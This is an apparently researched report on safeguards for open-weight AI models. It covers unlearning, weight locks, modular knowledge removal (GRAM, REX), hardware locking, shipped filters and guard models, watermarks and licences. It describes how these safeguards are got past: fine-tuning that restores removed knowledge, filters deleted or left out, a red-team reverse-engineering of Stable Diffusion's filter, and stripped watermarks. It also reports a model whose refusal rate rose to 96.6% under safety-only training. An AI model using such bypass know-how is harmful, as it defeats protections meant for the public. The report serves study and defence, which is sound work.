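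Step counts are also a rough measure, because the amount of text and computing power used in each step varies. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, although the attack in *Deep Ignorance* took much longer.

Methods that resist fine-tuning for longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) similarly observes that defences against fine-tuning typically remove too much. Its own method, K-FADE, is designed to be precise and doesn't resist fine-tuning. However, a developer can reapply the same edit afterwards and restore most of its effect. A company that lets customers fine-tune a model on its servers could do this before deploying the result, but it can't make someone with a downloaded copy do the same.

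### Tests from November 2026

Proud and Fram looked for an existing method that could remove an ability cleanly and durably from public models of up to 8 billion weights. They used harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, including capital cities, the directors of invented films and the programming language Perl. No method they tried met all their requirements.

The Perl experiments show why it is hard to make a restriction in the weights both precise and durable. When Proud and Fram applied RMU to all 36 layers of a model, its ability to write working Perl declined slowly and then collapsed. In one run, the share of problems it solved fell from 45.5% to 11.4% within six training steps. Broad edits like this often damaged the model's ability to write Bash, another programming language, before they had removed enough of its Perl ability. Editing a single layer weakened Perl more gradually,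 and in all five runs Proud and Fram could stop when Perl was substantially weaker and the other abilities were still within their limits. Fine-tuning on just eight examples then restored at least half of the lost performance in every case.

A model can also fail to give an answer that it can still pick from a list. Two edited models refused all 159 of the test questions about geography. When given a list of possible answers that included the right one, they chose it about 91% of the time, compared with 96% for the unedited model. This evidence is limited because a much smaller model had written the lists, and its own most common answers were about as accurate overall. Still, a developer who tests a model only with direct questions could wrongly conclude that it has lost the knowledge needed to answer them.

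Rounding the weights for release can also weaken unlearning. Developers often train a model with more precise numbers than they publish, and rounding can erase a change of less than about 0.2% to 0.4% of a weight. In two early runs, the rounded copies kept less than half, and as little as about a seventh, of the unlearning effect that Proud and Fram had measured during training. A developer who tests only the training copy may therefore overestimate the protection in the published one. Rounding also erased the effects of some very gentle attacks, but not those of slightly stronger ones, so it isn't a defence.

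Proud and Fram conclude that unlearning after training is not currently enough on its own to support a safety case for an open-weight model, meaning a structured argument that the model's risks are acceptably low.

### Making fine-tuning more expensive

Another approach leaves the knowledge in place and makes the model harder to fine-tune for any purpose. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues, 2026) defines a locked model as one that performs almost as well as the original but requires at least κ times the resources to adapt to a new task, where κ is greater than 1.

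They first rule out some simpler locks, including the kind of rescaling that Rosati and colleagues used to slow an unfiltered model's learning. An attacker who inspects the weights can detect the imbalance and correct it with almost no effort. Using training to search for a better-hidden version is also difficult, because the lock is supposed to obstruct training.

Sakamoto and colleagues at Apple propose their own method, DLR-Lock, which relies on a difference between running a model and training it. A computer running a model can discard each layer's result once the next layer has used it. To train the model, it has to keep those results or calculate them again, because it needs them to work out how to change each weight. DLR-Lock replaces certain blocks of the network with much deeper and thinner ones that do nearly the same calculation with a similar number of weights. The new blocks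 add up to about 150 layers each, so there are many more results to keep or recalculate during training.

They tested fine-tuning mainly on Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. Fine-tuning the locked model to its best result took at least 6.4 times as much computation as fine-tuning the original to the same result, and the locked model never matched the original's best. The lock also made the model somewhat less capable. For example, its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 40.3% to 36.8%. On a larger model, even with specially written software, the lock made reading long texts take 22% longer, and the percentage slowdown was greater for shorter texts.

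Everyone who fine-tunes the model pays the higher price, including someone adapting it to a neglected language, and a determined attacker may still be able to afford it. At the minimum of 6.4 times the usual cost, an attack that now costs tens of dollars would cost perhaps a few hundred. Sakamoto and colleagues measured a 109-fold difference in processor time with unoptimised software, which would raise the cost to thousands of dollars, but they consider that figure too high for a well-optimised model. An attacker could also convert the deep blocks back into ordinary ones. Sakamoto and colleagues found that this costs about as much as making the lock, but only one person has to pay for it and can then share the unlocked copy with everyone else.

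*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) aims more narrowly to stop later training from giving a released model one designated ability, while keeping the model useful. This kind of restriction would hinder people who fine-tune models for harmless purposes less.

### GRAM: deciding where knowledge goes

Unlearning is difficult partly because hazardous and harmless knowledge share the same weights. Gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) separate the two kinds of knowledge during training, so the developer can later delete the hazardous part. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues developed the method at the company AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic and published it in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (July 2026).

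Language models consist of a stack of layers, and GRAM adds small groups of neurons, or modules, to a block in each layer. Every category of hazardous knowledge has its own module. If *h* is the input to the enlarged block, its output is

*E*₁(*h*) + *m*₂*E*₂(*h*) + … + *m*ₙ*E*ₙ(*h*).

*E*₁ is the core, which is always active. Each of the other *E* terms is a module, and its *m* is 1 when the module is on and 0 when it is off. The training rule depends on the kind of text:

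- On general text, the core predicts the next token and learns from its mistakes. Some of the time, a randomly chosen module joins in and learns as well, so that the core gets used to working both with and without modules.
- On text from a hazardous category, such as virology, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. The module always learns from the result, while the core and the rest of the shared network learn from it only some of the time.

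Virology knowledge therefore builds up mainly in the virology module. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the strictest form of the rule, in which the general weights stay frozen whenever the model learns from virology text, but in their main experiment, Roland and colleagues let those weights learn from it half of the time.

In tests on small models, raising this proportion from none to all improved general performance and performance on the hazardous categories the model was supposed to keep. But the model also retained more of a category after Roland and colleagues deleted that category's module, because more of that knowledge had reached the core.

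For an open-weight release, the developer has to delete the module from the file. If the weights stayed in the file and the software only switched them off, anyone could switch them back on.

### Testing GRAM on children's stories

Roland and colleagues first tried the method on 2 million synthetic children's stories covering 48 topics. They used a model with 26 million weights and separate modules for four of the topics, including alien encounters and deadlines. For comparison, they trained five models from scratch on filtered data, one with all four topics removed and four that each kept one of them.

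They measured performance by compute ratio. A ratio of 0.5 means the model predicts text as well as an ordinary model did halfway through its training, and a ratio of 1 means it matches the fully trained ordinary model. They also fine-tuned each model on a small sample of the removed topics to see how much performance it regained.

One comparison method was MaxEnt, which unlearns a topic after training by making the model as uncertain as possible about it. Another was low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a small set of trainable weights to a model and leaves the original ones unchanged. Roland and colleagues trained a filtered model and then added one LoRA adapter for each topic.

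| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtered model with LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The ratio is as high as 0.77 for a topic the model is supposed to lack because the core can still predict children's stories in general, and much of that skill applies to a story about aliens. GRAM closely matched filtering, while the topics MaxEnt had suppressed came back almost completely.

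In one story prompt that illustrates the change, a boy wakes before dawn to a strange whirring sound. GRAM's continuation had him find a small alien in his yard when the alien module was on, and see tiny robots working in the fields when the module was deleted.

### Virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics

In the next experiment, Roland and colleagues trained a model with 800 million weights on real text. They used 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens from each of four specialist subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Lisp stood in for specialised code that a developer might want to restrict.

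Deleting a module removed knowledge of a subject about as well as never training on it, and the model's general performance stayed close to that of a model trained on everything. GRAM also resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtering did, while MaxEnt again lost most of its effect. However, the attack trained repeatedly on only half a million tokens from each subject, so it represents an attacker with little text to work with. The attack in *Deep Ignorance* used a far larger collection of papers. Roland and colleagues expect an attacker with more text to partly restore the knowledge even in a filtered model.

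A developer that wants only one public model could get much the same result by filtering its training data, but GRAM also produces a fuller model for trusted users in the same training run. Four modules that can each be on or off give 16 configurations, and filtering would require 16 training runs to produce them all. A biosecurity laboratory could use a version with only the virology module, while the public downloads one with no modules.

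These configurations are useful only if the modules work together. GRAM normally trains no more than one module at a time, but Roland and colleagues found that virology performance held steady when they turned on all four. LoRA adapters matched GRAM when used one at a time but interfered with one another when combined.

GRAM also worked better than filtering when labels were missing, which is a serious problem for any developer sorting trillions of tokens. Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half the training data of a 400-million-weight model. Filtering treated the unlabelled text as general text, so the model learned from the hazardous documents in it. GRAM trained all its modules on the unlabelled text. After the researchers deleted the modules, GRAM's compute ratio on the hazardous subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering. They suggest that once a module starts to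 specialise in virology, it absorbs most of what the model learns from similar text, labelled or not.

In that test, the missing labels were random, but real classifiers make systematic errors, such as overlooking a podcast that explains a laboratory technique in everyday words. Roland and colleagues list such errors as a topic for further research.

### Larger models and remaining limits

Roland and colleagues also trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, using more training text for larger models. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size. On the removed subjects, larger models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size, and fine-tuning recovered less of the difference.

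This is encouraging, but in absolute terms the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones. Misuse depends more on what a model can do than on how far it trails an unrestricted model of the same size. The attack also used the same amount of text for every model size while the training data grew, which would make larger models look harder to attack. The team trained each of the two largest sizes only once.

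All of these experiments scored models on how well they predicted text. A model that predicts virology papers badly is probably less useful for laboratory work, but Roland and colleagues did not test it on practical tasks. They also did not train the models to follow instructions, as developers do before releasing a chatbot. That later training could strengthen or weaken the separation between the core and the modules.

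Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model and says it may never do so. It also notes that some hazardous abilities may be too closely tied to general knowledge for any method to separate them. Moonshot had difficulty removing hacking skill from Kimi K3.1 Pro while keeping its programming skill, which suggests that hacking may be one of these abilities.

### Moving knowledge in a finished model

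GRAM has to be part of training from the start. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tried to separate the knowledge in existing models. Their method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models, which divide many of their weights into groups called experts. A component called a router sends each token to a few experts.

REX adds eight new experts to every mixture-of-experts layer. They start as copies of the experts that the model uses more for hazardous text than for ordinary text. Further training teaches the router to send hazardous text to the new experts. Both kinds of text train the router, but only hazardous text updates the new experts and only general text updates the original ones. The developer then removes the new experts and applies a light round of RMU to reduce any hazardous knowledge left in the model. As with GRAM, the developer can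 keep the complete model for authorised users.

Jin and colleagues, at Shanghai AI Laboratory, tested REX on three open-weight models. They then gave each model ordinary fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of instructions, from which they had removed the life-science material. The table gives scores on the WMDP biology questions, where guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Original | RMU, before and after fine-tuning | REX, before and after fine-tuning |
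|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 83.2% | 44.1% → 78.3% | 32.4% → 42.8% |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4% | 37.4% → 82.0% | 29.6% → 55.0% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 78.9% | 29.2% → 60.8% | 33.6% → 41.3% |

The model also ended with less hazardous knowledge under REX than under any of the eight other unlearning methods in the study, except those that badly damaged it. REX itself did moderate damage, lowering Qwen3.5's MMLU score from 82.4% to 77.2% before fine-tuning, with most of the loss in biology and health.

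The comparison is weaker evidence that REX resists tampering, because Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the REX models with the new experts still in place and removed the experts afterwards. The experts could absorb any hazardous knowledge that the training revived, and removing them would then remove that knowledge too. The RMU models had no such experts. A developer could follow the REX procedure before publishing a model, but someone who fine-tunes the published version doesn't have the extra experts and has no reason to remove anything. The figures show that a developer can finish training a model without bringing the hazardous knowledge back, which Roland and colleagues didn't test for GRAM, but they don't show how long the published model would resist an attacker.

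### Encrypted and hardware-locked weights

A developer can also leave a model's abilities unchanged and try to control where it runs. Most such designs aim to prevent theft. They can stop an unauthorised person from using a copy, but an authorised user can still ask the model for anything it knows.

*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes three ways to tie weights to hardware. A developer can encrypt the weights so that only a secure enclave, a protected area inside a processor, can decrypt them. It can make the model's calculations depend on tiny physical differences that identify each chip. Or it can build the weights permanently into the chip, so there is no separate file to copy.

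*LLA* (2025) proposes altering a generative model's weights according to a secret key. The developer can then distribute the file publicly, but the model works properly only on a processor with the right key. *Authority Backdoor* (2025) trains an image classifier to answer correctly only when the image comes with a signal tied to an approved device. Without that signal, its answers are useless.

Fine-tuning can weaken the lock in these schemes because it changes the weights. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) addresses this with AdaLoc, which keeps a selected subset of the weights inside a secure enclave. This is meant to let an authorised user adapt the model without breaking the lock.

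A lock can fail without anyone breaking into the hardware. HPNN, an early scheme, produced models that needed a secret key held in the device. According to *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (2026), later researchers recovered information about the key from the locked weights, the model's design and its answers to queries. The paper also notes that a lock may stop people from running a copied file elsewhere but still let them extract usable weights or keep querying an approved device. If someone extracts the weights, the developer can withhold future updates and keys but can't recall the extracted weights.

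Casper and colleagues consider hardware locking useful for niche applications at best. It requires specialised, secure equipment, which smaller developers may not be able to afford, and it would be difficult to maintain across the many kinds of hardware people use to run open models.

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, which avoids the need for a trusted chip. A developer could publish an encrypted model and keep sole control over encrypting the inputs, so users would have to send each request through the developer's API first. Researchers have mainly used the technique to protect private data. Casper and colleagues report that existing systems can handle only models with tens of millions of weights, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has more than a thousand times as many.

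## What do the code and filters shipped with a model protect?

Unlike data filtering, refusal training and unlearning, the default prompts, filters and watermarks in usage code do not change the weights. Anyone who runs the weights with different code can therefore omit these safeguards.

### What happens to a request

Suppose a small company builds a homework helper for teenagers on a downloaded language model and uses every safeguard available to it. A pupil's question goes through the same stages as a question to a hosted chatbot (system prompt, input filter, model, output filter), but the company chooses and runs them itself. It can also watermark the text as the model generates it. The inference code calculates a probability for every possible next token and picks one, and the watermark slightly biases these picks towards a secret pattern that a detector can look for later. For an image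 model, the code usually adds the watermark to the finished picture.

Filters are separate from the model's weights, and any program written for the model's architecture can run those weights. The image model FLUX.2 [dev], for example, runs in its developer's code and in two widely used programs, Diffusers and ComfyUI. A filter in one program is missing from the others unless somebody adds it there. A person can therefore end up without a filter by deleting it, choosing software that never had it, or not knowing it existed. The homework company might also drop a filter because a guard model takes up memory, slows replies and sometimes blocks harmless questions.

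### Stable Diffusion's image filter

Stable Diffusion's public release in August 2022 included a filter for explicit images but no documentation of how it worked. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) used the public code to work out how the filter operated.

The filter acted on finished pictures. It used CLIP, an OpenAI model that converts images and text into lists of numbers, with similar lists for a picture and a caption that fits it. The filter compared the picture's list, *x*, with 17 stored lists, *c*₁ to *c*₁₇, each representing a forbidden concept. It blacked out the picture if, for any concept *i*,

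similarity(*x*, *c*ᵢ) > *t*ᵢ,

where *t*ᵢ was the threshold for that concept. Three further concepts, all depictions of children, worked differently. A picture close to one of them lowered the other 17 thresholds, which made the filter stricter.

The code contained the numbers for each concept but not the words behind them. The developers told Rando and colleagues that they had hidden the words to limit users' exposure to explicit material. The researchers converted candidate words into numbers and compared them with those in the code. They recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and found near-perfect matches for the other two. All 17 were sexual, so the filter let through violence and gore, including violent pictures of children. It also missed some sexual images, because it judged each picture as a whole and harmless details could outweigh the explicit part.

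The filter also wrongly blocked images. When the researchers asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, it blocked 8 of 15 pictures, none of them explicit. The same request with Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz or an unnamed man or woman never triggered it. CLIP placed pictures of Trump close to one of the forbidden concepts, which nobody could have predicted from reading the code.

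The filter was optional in practice because the image generator didn't depend on it. The version that researchers received before the public release had no filter until three days before that release, when the developers added one as a separate module. Anyone running the model on their own computer could also run it without the module, as the researchers had.

Rando and colleagues were more concerned about people who wanted to keep the filter. A developer who wrongly assumed that a "safety filter" covered violence had no documentation showing otherwise, and so no reason to add a second filter. The researchers recommended publishing what a filter covers and where it fails. They also thought that removing sexual content from the training data would probably prevent more misuse than any output filter.

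### FLUX and the duty to filter

Black Forest Labs, which develops the FLUX image models, now combines these approaches. According to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [dev]* model card, the company filtered sexual material out of the training data, fine-tuned the model to suppress certain concepts, and put filters for sexual and copyright-infringing content in the model's repository. The filters check both the model's inputs and its outputs.

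Black Forest Labs' *FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1* also requires users either to run a filter against unlawful or infringing content or to review the model's output before showing or sending it to anyone. Users can choose a different filter from the one supplied, and the requirement also covers derivatives. The company's *EU Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* (2026) give paying customers the same choice between filtering and review, but let the company require reasonable filters that it provides or endorses.

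These terms do not cover every FLUX model. Black Forest Labs explains in *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) that it released the smallest versions, FLUX.2 [klein] 4B, under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that does not require filtering. These models are among the easiest to run privately, and the company expects the [klein] family to be the most widely used on people's own computers.

Black Forest Labs bases its case for releasing them on safety training in the weights. It hired an outside firm, Cinder, to try to produce child sexual abuse material and sexual images of real people without their consent, using about 3,800 prompts across its own models and competitors'. Fine-tuning before release had reduced successful attempts by 77% to 98%, and the fewest attempts succeeded on the [klein] models. The company says standard moderation in deployment can nearly eliminate the remaining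 successes, but this helps only if the deployer uses it. The tests did not measure how well the safeguards survive further fine-tuning.

Keeping a filter running on a downloaded FLUX model is up to the deployer, but on its hosted FLUX.1 Kontext [pro] service, Black Forest Labs gives customers no way to remove the filters for these two kinds of image.

### Guard models that anyone can use

Developers have released guard models that others can use to check the inputs or outputs of a language model of their choice. Examples include Meta's Llama Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. Most guard models are themselves language models, fine-tuned to label prompts or replies.

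Meta reports that, on its own test set, Llama Guard 4 caught 69% of unsafe English replies (its recall) and wrongly flagged 11% of safe ones (its false positive rate). In other languages, it caught 43% of unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 3% of safe ones.

When harmful replies are rare, an 11% false positive rate means that most flagged replies are harmless. If 100 of every 10,000 replies are unsafe, a guard with these English error rates catches 69 of them and misses 31. It also flags about 1,090 harmless replies, which make up about 94% of everything it flags. The company with the homework helper would have to block every flagged reply, pay someone to check them, or loosen the filter.

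Researchers often combine the two goals of catching harm and avoiding false alarms into one number, the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

where precision is the share of flagged items that really are harmful. A perfect guard scores 100. The Qwen team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) compares several guard models on public test sets, with these average F1 scores:

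| Guard model | English prompts | English replies | Multilingual prompts | Multilingual replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 79.4 | 70.7 | 46.6 | 65.8 |
| Llama Guard 4, 12B | 75.9 | 67.5 | 41.7 | 53.4 |
| WildGuard, 7B | 85.8 | 79.9 | 43.9 | 63.5 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen, 7B | 87.0 | 74.0 | 80.9 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 90.0 | 83.9 | 85.0 | 77.6 |

Llama Guard 4 scores lower than Llama Guard 3 in every column, but Meta found that it matched or exceeded the older model overall. The two companies used different test sets, and a guard's score depends heavily on which definition of "harmful" the test uses.

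The Qwen team examined this problem and found, for example, that WildGuard agreed well with one public test set but flagged far too much on another. The team therefore gave Qwen3Guard a third label, "controversial", between "safe" and "unsafe". Deployers can treat controversial items as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). On ToxicChat, a set of real questions to a chatbot, the 8B model scored 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On prompts in 30 less widely covered languages, it scored higher in strict mode, with 83.9 compared with 43.9 in loose mode.

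Qwen3Guard's averages in the table use the better of its two modes on each test, but a deployer has to pick one mode before knowing what users will ask. In either mode alone, the 8B model averages about 86 on English prompts, slightly below PolyGuard. It still leads on English replies, because the two modes' scores differ much less there.

Most open guard models check a reply only after it is complete. If a chatbot displays text as it writes, the user has already seen the reply by then. A second version of Qwen3Guard checks each token as the model produces it, so the software can stop a harmful reply partway through, with a modest loss of accuracy.

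OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard handles disagreements over what counts as harmful by letting the deployer write a content policy in ordinary language. The guard then reasons about whether a text breaks that policy. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) tested the models on several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right under all of them. The larger model was correct 46.3% of the time and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with 32.5% for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 52.2% for OpenAI's unreleased internal guard. On two easier public test sets, the released guards had F1 scores of about 83 and 79 to 80.

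This flexibility has drawbacks. OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, which is also slow and expensive to run on every message. In its own services, OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to select which content its internal guard checks, and sometimes runs that guard in the background while the user reads the response. A small deployer would have to build a similar system or accept the delay.

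Some guard models are also harder to obtain than others. Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard are free to download under Apache 2.0, but a developer who wants to add Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* has to register on its page with a full legal name, date of birth and organisation.

### Using a guard model to train the weights

A developer can also use a guard model before release, to train the main model. The Qwen team did this with Qwen3-4B, a small language model, by rewarding it for replies that Qwen3Guard labelled safe. When safety was the only goal, a separate guard judged 100% of the replies safe, but the model's refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. The team then also rewarded helpfulness and penalised refusals. The share of replies judged safe rose from 64.7% to 98.1%, while the refusal rate fell to 5.3%. A different judge, a large Qwen model, rated 47.5% of replies safe before training and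 86.5% after. These figures are for the model without extended reasoning.

This improvement doesn't depend on anyone running Qwen3Guard later. But it should be no harder to undo than other refusal training, and the team did not test whether it survives fine-tuning. A deployer who also runs the guard gets a second check that still works if fine-tuning on harmless company documents weakens the model's refusals.

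### Watermarks in the code and in the weights

Watermarks help people recognise machine-made output after it has spread, whereas filters are meant to stop harmful output. The FLUX.2 [dev] inference code includes an example of a watermark that makes small changes to a picture's pixels. The repository also links to C2PA, an industry standard for recording a file's origin in metadata stored alongside the picture. Software has to add the watermark and the metadata after the model has generated the picture, so running the same weights in a program without that step produces unmarked pictures.

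A developer can instead put the watermark in the weights by training the model to produce marked output. There is then no separate watermarking step to leave out, so anyone who wants unmarked output has to alter the weights or interfere with the model's calculations.

In 2024, Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which came out of a workshop with GitHub, judged this technically infeasible for language models. It found no robust watermark for text from any model, open or closed, but considered methods for images, audio and video more promising. Researchers have since worked on watermarks for open-weight language models, but Tse and colleagues warn that people can still strip or circumvent them by fine-tuning the model, editing its weights or changing how it runs. A watermark in the weights should outlast a change of software, but people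 can remove it by altering the weights, as they can with refusal training.

Developers can also mark the weights so that an investigator can tell which model a derivative came from. The mark does not identify the model's output. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* compares such techniques to fingerprinting in criminal investigations, because people can defeat both with some effort, but not everyone will.

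All these marks are better at confirming that something is machine-made than at ruling it out. A FLUX watermark is good evidence that FLUX made the picture. If a detector finds no watermark, the picture could be a photograph, another model's output, or a FLUX picture made without the watermarking step.

### Is a removable filter worth shipping?

The UK AI Security Institute recommends add-on safeguards even though it accepts that anyone can trivially disable them. It cites three benefits, some more convincing than others: preventing accidents, hindering unsophisticated misuse and giving other developers something to build into their products. The obvious objection is that the people most determined to misuse a model are also the most likely to remove its safeguards.

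The strongest case for shipping a filter is that it prevents accidents, because the person it protects is often not the person who could remove it. A pupil using the homework helper can't reach the company's server, so if the company keeps its output filter, the pupil is as protected as on any hosted service with the same filter. Partnership on AI similarly separates reckless use from deliberate misuse and argues that product-safety rules should address both. Stable Diffusion's filter couldn't stop someone intent on making explicit images, but it could keep a person who asked for an innocent picture from receiving an explicit one.

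The claim about unskilled misuse is weaker. A beginner may not know how to remove a filter from a program, but only needs to find a version without one. People can already download models with the refusals removed, and removing a filter takes less skill than removing refusals. A filter may still deter someone acting on impulse, who tries the official version, gets a black square and gives up.

Removable safeguards also help honest deployers, who can adapt them to their own needs. Basdevant and colleagues argue that a model lacks the context to judge whether a request is misuse. The homework company knows that its users are teenagers, while a publisher of crime novels may need violent scenes that the homework company would block. Both could download the same weights and give gpt-oss-safeguard different policies. OpenAI has published ready-made policies for teenagers, covering subjects such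 as dangerous challenges and harmful body ideals, which would save the homework company much of the work of writing its own. The developer can also improve a filter without retraining the main model, although deployers have to choose to install the update.

How much filters help depends on how many deployers keep one running. Black Forest Labs says it may contact known deployers of FLUX.2 [dev] at random to check that they filter or review their output, but the model card doesn't report how many it has contacted or what it found. These checks can reach only deployers the company knows about. The card lists 223,253 downloads in a single month, which is a poor estimate of the number of deployers because one person can download a model many times and most copies may never serve anyone else. A useful survey would count public apps separately from private copies, since removing an app's filter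 affects people who had no say in the decision.

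## Do licences and use policies bind the people who download a model?

The duty to filter or review FLUX output is a licence term, so it works only if people follow it or someone can enforce it. Both become less likely when copies circulate without the terms.

### Separate licences for data, code and weights

A licence is permission, usually with conditions, to do something that the law would otherwise reserve for the owner. One AI release can have several licences, because datasets, software and weights raise different legal questions. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, a United Nations University report by Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026), describes the usual choices for each.

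*Code* usually has an open-source licence. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 allow almost any use, including in closed products. Copyleft licences such as the GNU General Public License (GPL) require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code under the same licence. *Datasets* often have Creative Commons licences, some of which forbid commercial use or sharing altered versions. *Weights* are the most disputed component. Some developers release them under ordinary software licences, while others write licences that forbid particular uses, such as surveillance.

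These conditions can conflict. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, give the example of an MIT-licensed application that runs a model with use restrictions, which was trained on a dataset limited to non-commercial use. They argue that no single licence for the application could satisfy all three sets of terms. Someone who read only the application's licence would not learn about either restriction.

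### Permissive licences, RAIL and the Llama licence

Licences for weights differ most in whether they forbid any uses and whether derivatives have to keep the restrictions.

| Licence | Forbidden uses | Main duty when sharing a copy or derivative |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive (MIT, Apache 2.0, BSD) | None | Include the licence text and keep copyright notices |
| Responsible AI licence (RAIL) | A list of harmful uses in the licence itself | Pass on the use restrictions |
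| Llama Community License | Uses listed in Meta's acceptable use policy, which is part of the licence | Pass on the use restrictions |

Researchers introduced RAIL in 2022 to add rules about how the model is used to the freedoms of an open-source licence. BLOOM and Stable Diffusion 2 both have licences of this kind. Stable Diffusion 2's licence forbids using the model to "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others" or to spread "verifiably false information and/or content with the purpose of harming others". The rule on false information depends on the user's purpose, which a filter usually can't determine. A fraudulent email can look exactly like an honest one, so a rule about purpose can cover misuse that no technical safeguard would catch.

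Meta lists forbidden uses in a separate document and makes the list binding through the Llama licence. Meta told the NTIA that the policy for Llama 2 "prohibits specific high risk use cases". Such policies can forbid uses that the model's own safeguards don't block. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, found that models answered requests for medical, financial and legal advice even though their developers' terms prohibited using them for professional advice.

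Most of the popular models have no acceptable use policy. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 61.4% had permissive licences and only 21.2% had an acceptable use policy mentioned in the model card or licence.

A developer can't reliably bind users by publishing a use policy alongside a permissive licence. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen but releases most Qwen models under Apache 2.0, and neither the model cards nor the licences refer to the policy. Apache 2.0 grants broad rights to use and modify the work, does not require users to accept further terms, and sets out all the conditions for redistribution. Chae and colleagues conclude that these terms leave no room for extra limits on use. A user who follows the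 licence and has never seen the policy could reasonably believe that every use is allowed.

A developer who puts restrictions in the licence cannot call the model "open source" under the standards described earlier, and may lose the lighter treatment that EU law gives some open-source models.

### Why a restriction on data may not reach the weights

If a developer trains a model on a dataset whose licence forbids commercial use, then publishes the weights under Apache 2.0, the ban does not automatically apply to the weights. Copyright law would normally extend the ban to the weights only if the developer needed permission to train on the data and the weights count as a derivative work of that data.

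US law allows some copying without permission, under a doctrine called fair use. If training on the dataset is fair use, the developer did not need the licence, and its conditions may not apply unless the developer separately agreed to them. Courts decide fair use case by case. In 2025, one federal court accepted Meta's fair use defence in a dispute over training, while another rejected the defence of ROSS Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on a competitor's material.

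The second condition, that a derivative work be substantially similar to a particular original, is harder to meet. Henderson and Lemley argue that a model will rarely meet it, because training turns an enormous number of documents into numbers that resemble none of them. The main exception is text or images that the model has memorised. The dataset's compiler has an even weaker claim than the people who created the documents. US copyright can protect a creative selection of material but not the underlying facts, and the United States has no separate right in databases.

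Even where a restriction carries over, people who download the weights may have no way of knowing. Jewitt and colleagues found that only 7.1% of 1.9 million models on Hugging Face named their training datasets.

This uncertainty also affects how to read compliance figures. An earlier audit, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), found a licence conflict in 17.5% of the links it could assess between a dataset and a model trained on it. A conflict arose, for example, when a developer used non-commercial data and gave the model a permissive licence. If Henderson and Lemley are right, some of those developers broke no binding rule. Data filtering avoids this problem because its effect on the weights doesn't depend on their legal status.

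### Does copyright protect the weights?

Whether copyright protects a model's weights determines against whom the developer can enforce the licence. If it does, anyone who copies the weights without permission infringes the copyright, even if they have never seen the licence. If it does not, the developer has to rely mainly on contract law, which generally binds only people who agreed to the terms.

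Henderson and Lemley think copyright probably doesn't protect most weights, for two reasons. The first is that US copyright requires a human author. The US Copyright Office compares writing a prompt to instructing a commissioned artist, and generally refuses to register the output. Similarly, developers choose the training data and methods, but an algorithm sets the billions of weights.

The second reason is that copyright does not cover processes or methods of operation, and weights are a set of instructions for calculating an output. *Shadow Derivatives* (McCabe, 2026) cites a similar point that the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein made about free speech. He wrote that people use source code to express ideas to one another, whereas weights serve only as instructions for a machine.

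Copyright protects object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though hardly anyone can read it, so one could argue that it should protect weights too. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is a translation of a program that a person wrote, and weights are not. A developer could instead argue that its model is a compressed store of works it owns. Henderson and Lemley think companies are unlikely to try this, because copyright owners who are suing AI companies make much the same argument about their own works.

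These are scholars' predictions and could be wrong. Chae and colleagues also think weights are unlikely to qualify for copyright, but they found no settled precedent. One expert whom Stinckwich and colleagues interviewed warned that weights may also fall outside European database rights, which would make it hard to enforce one standard licence worldwide.

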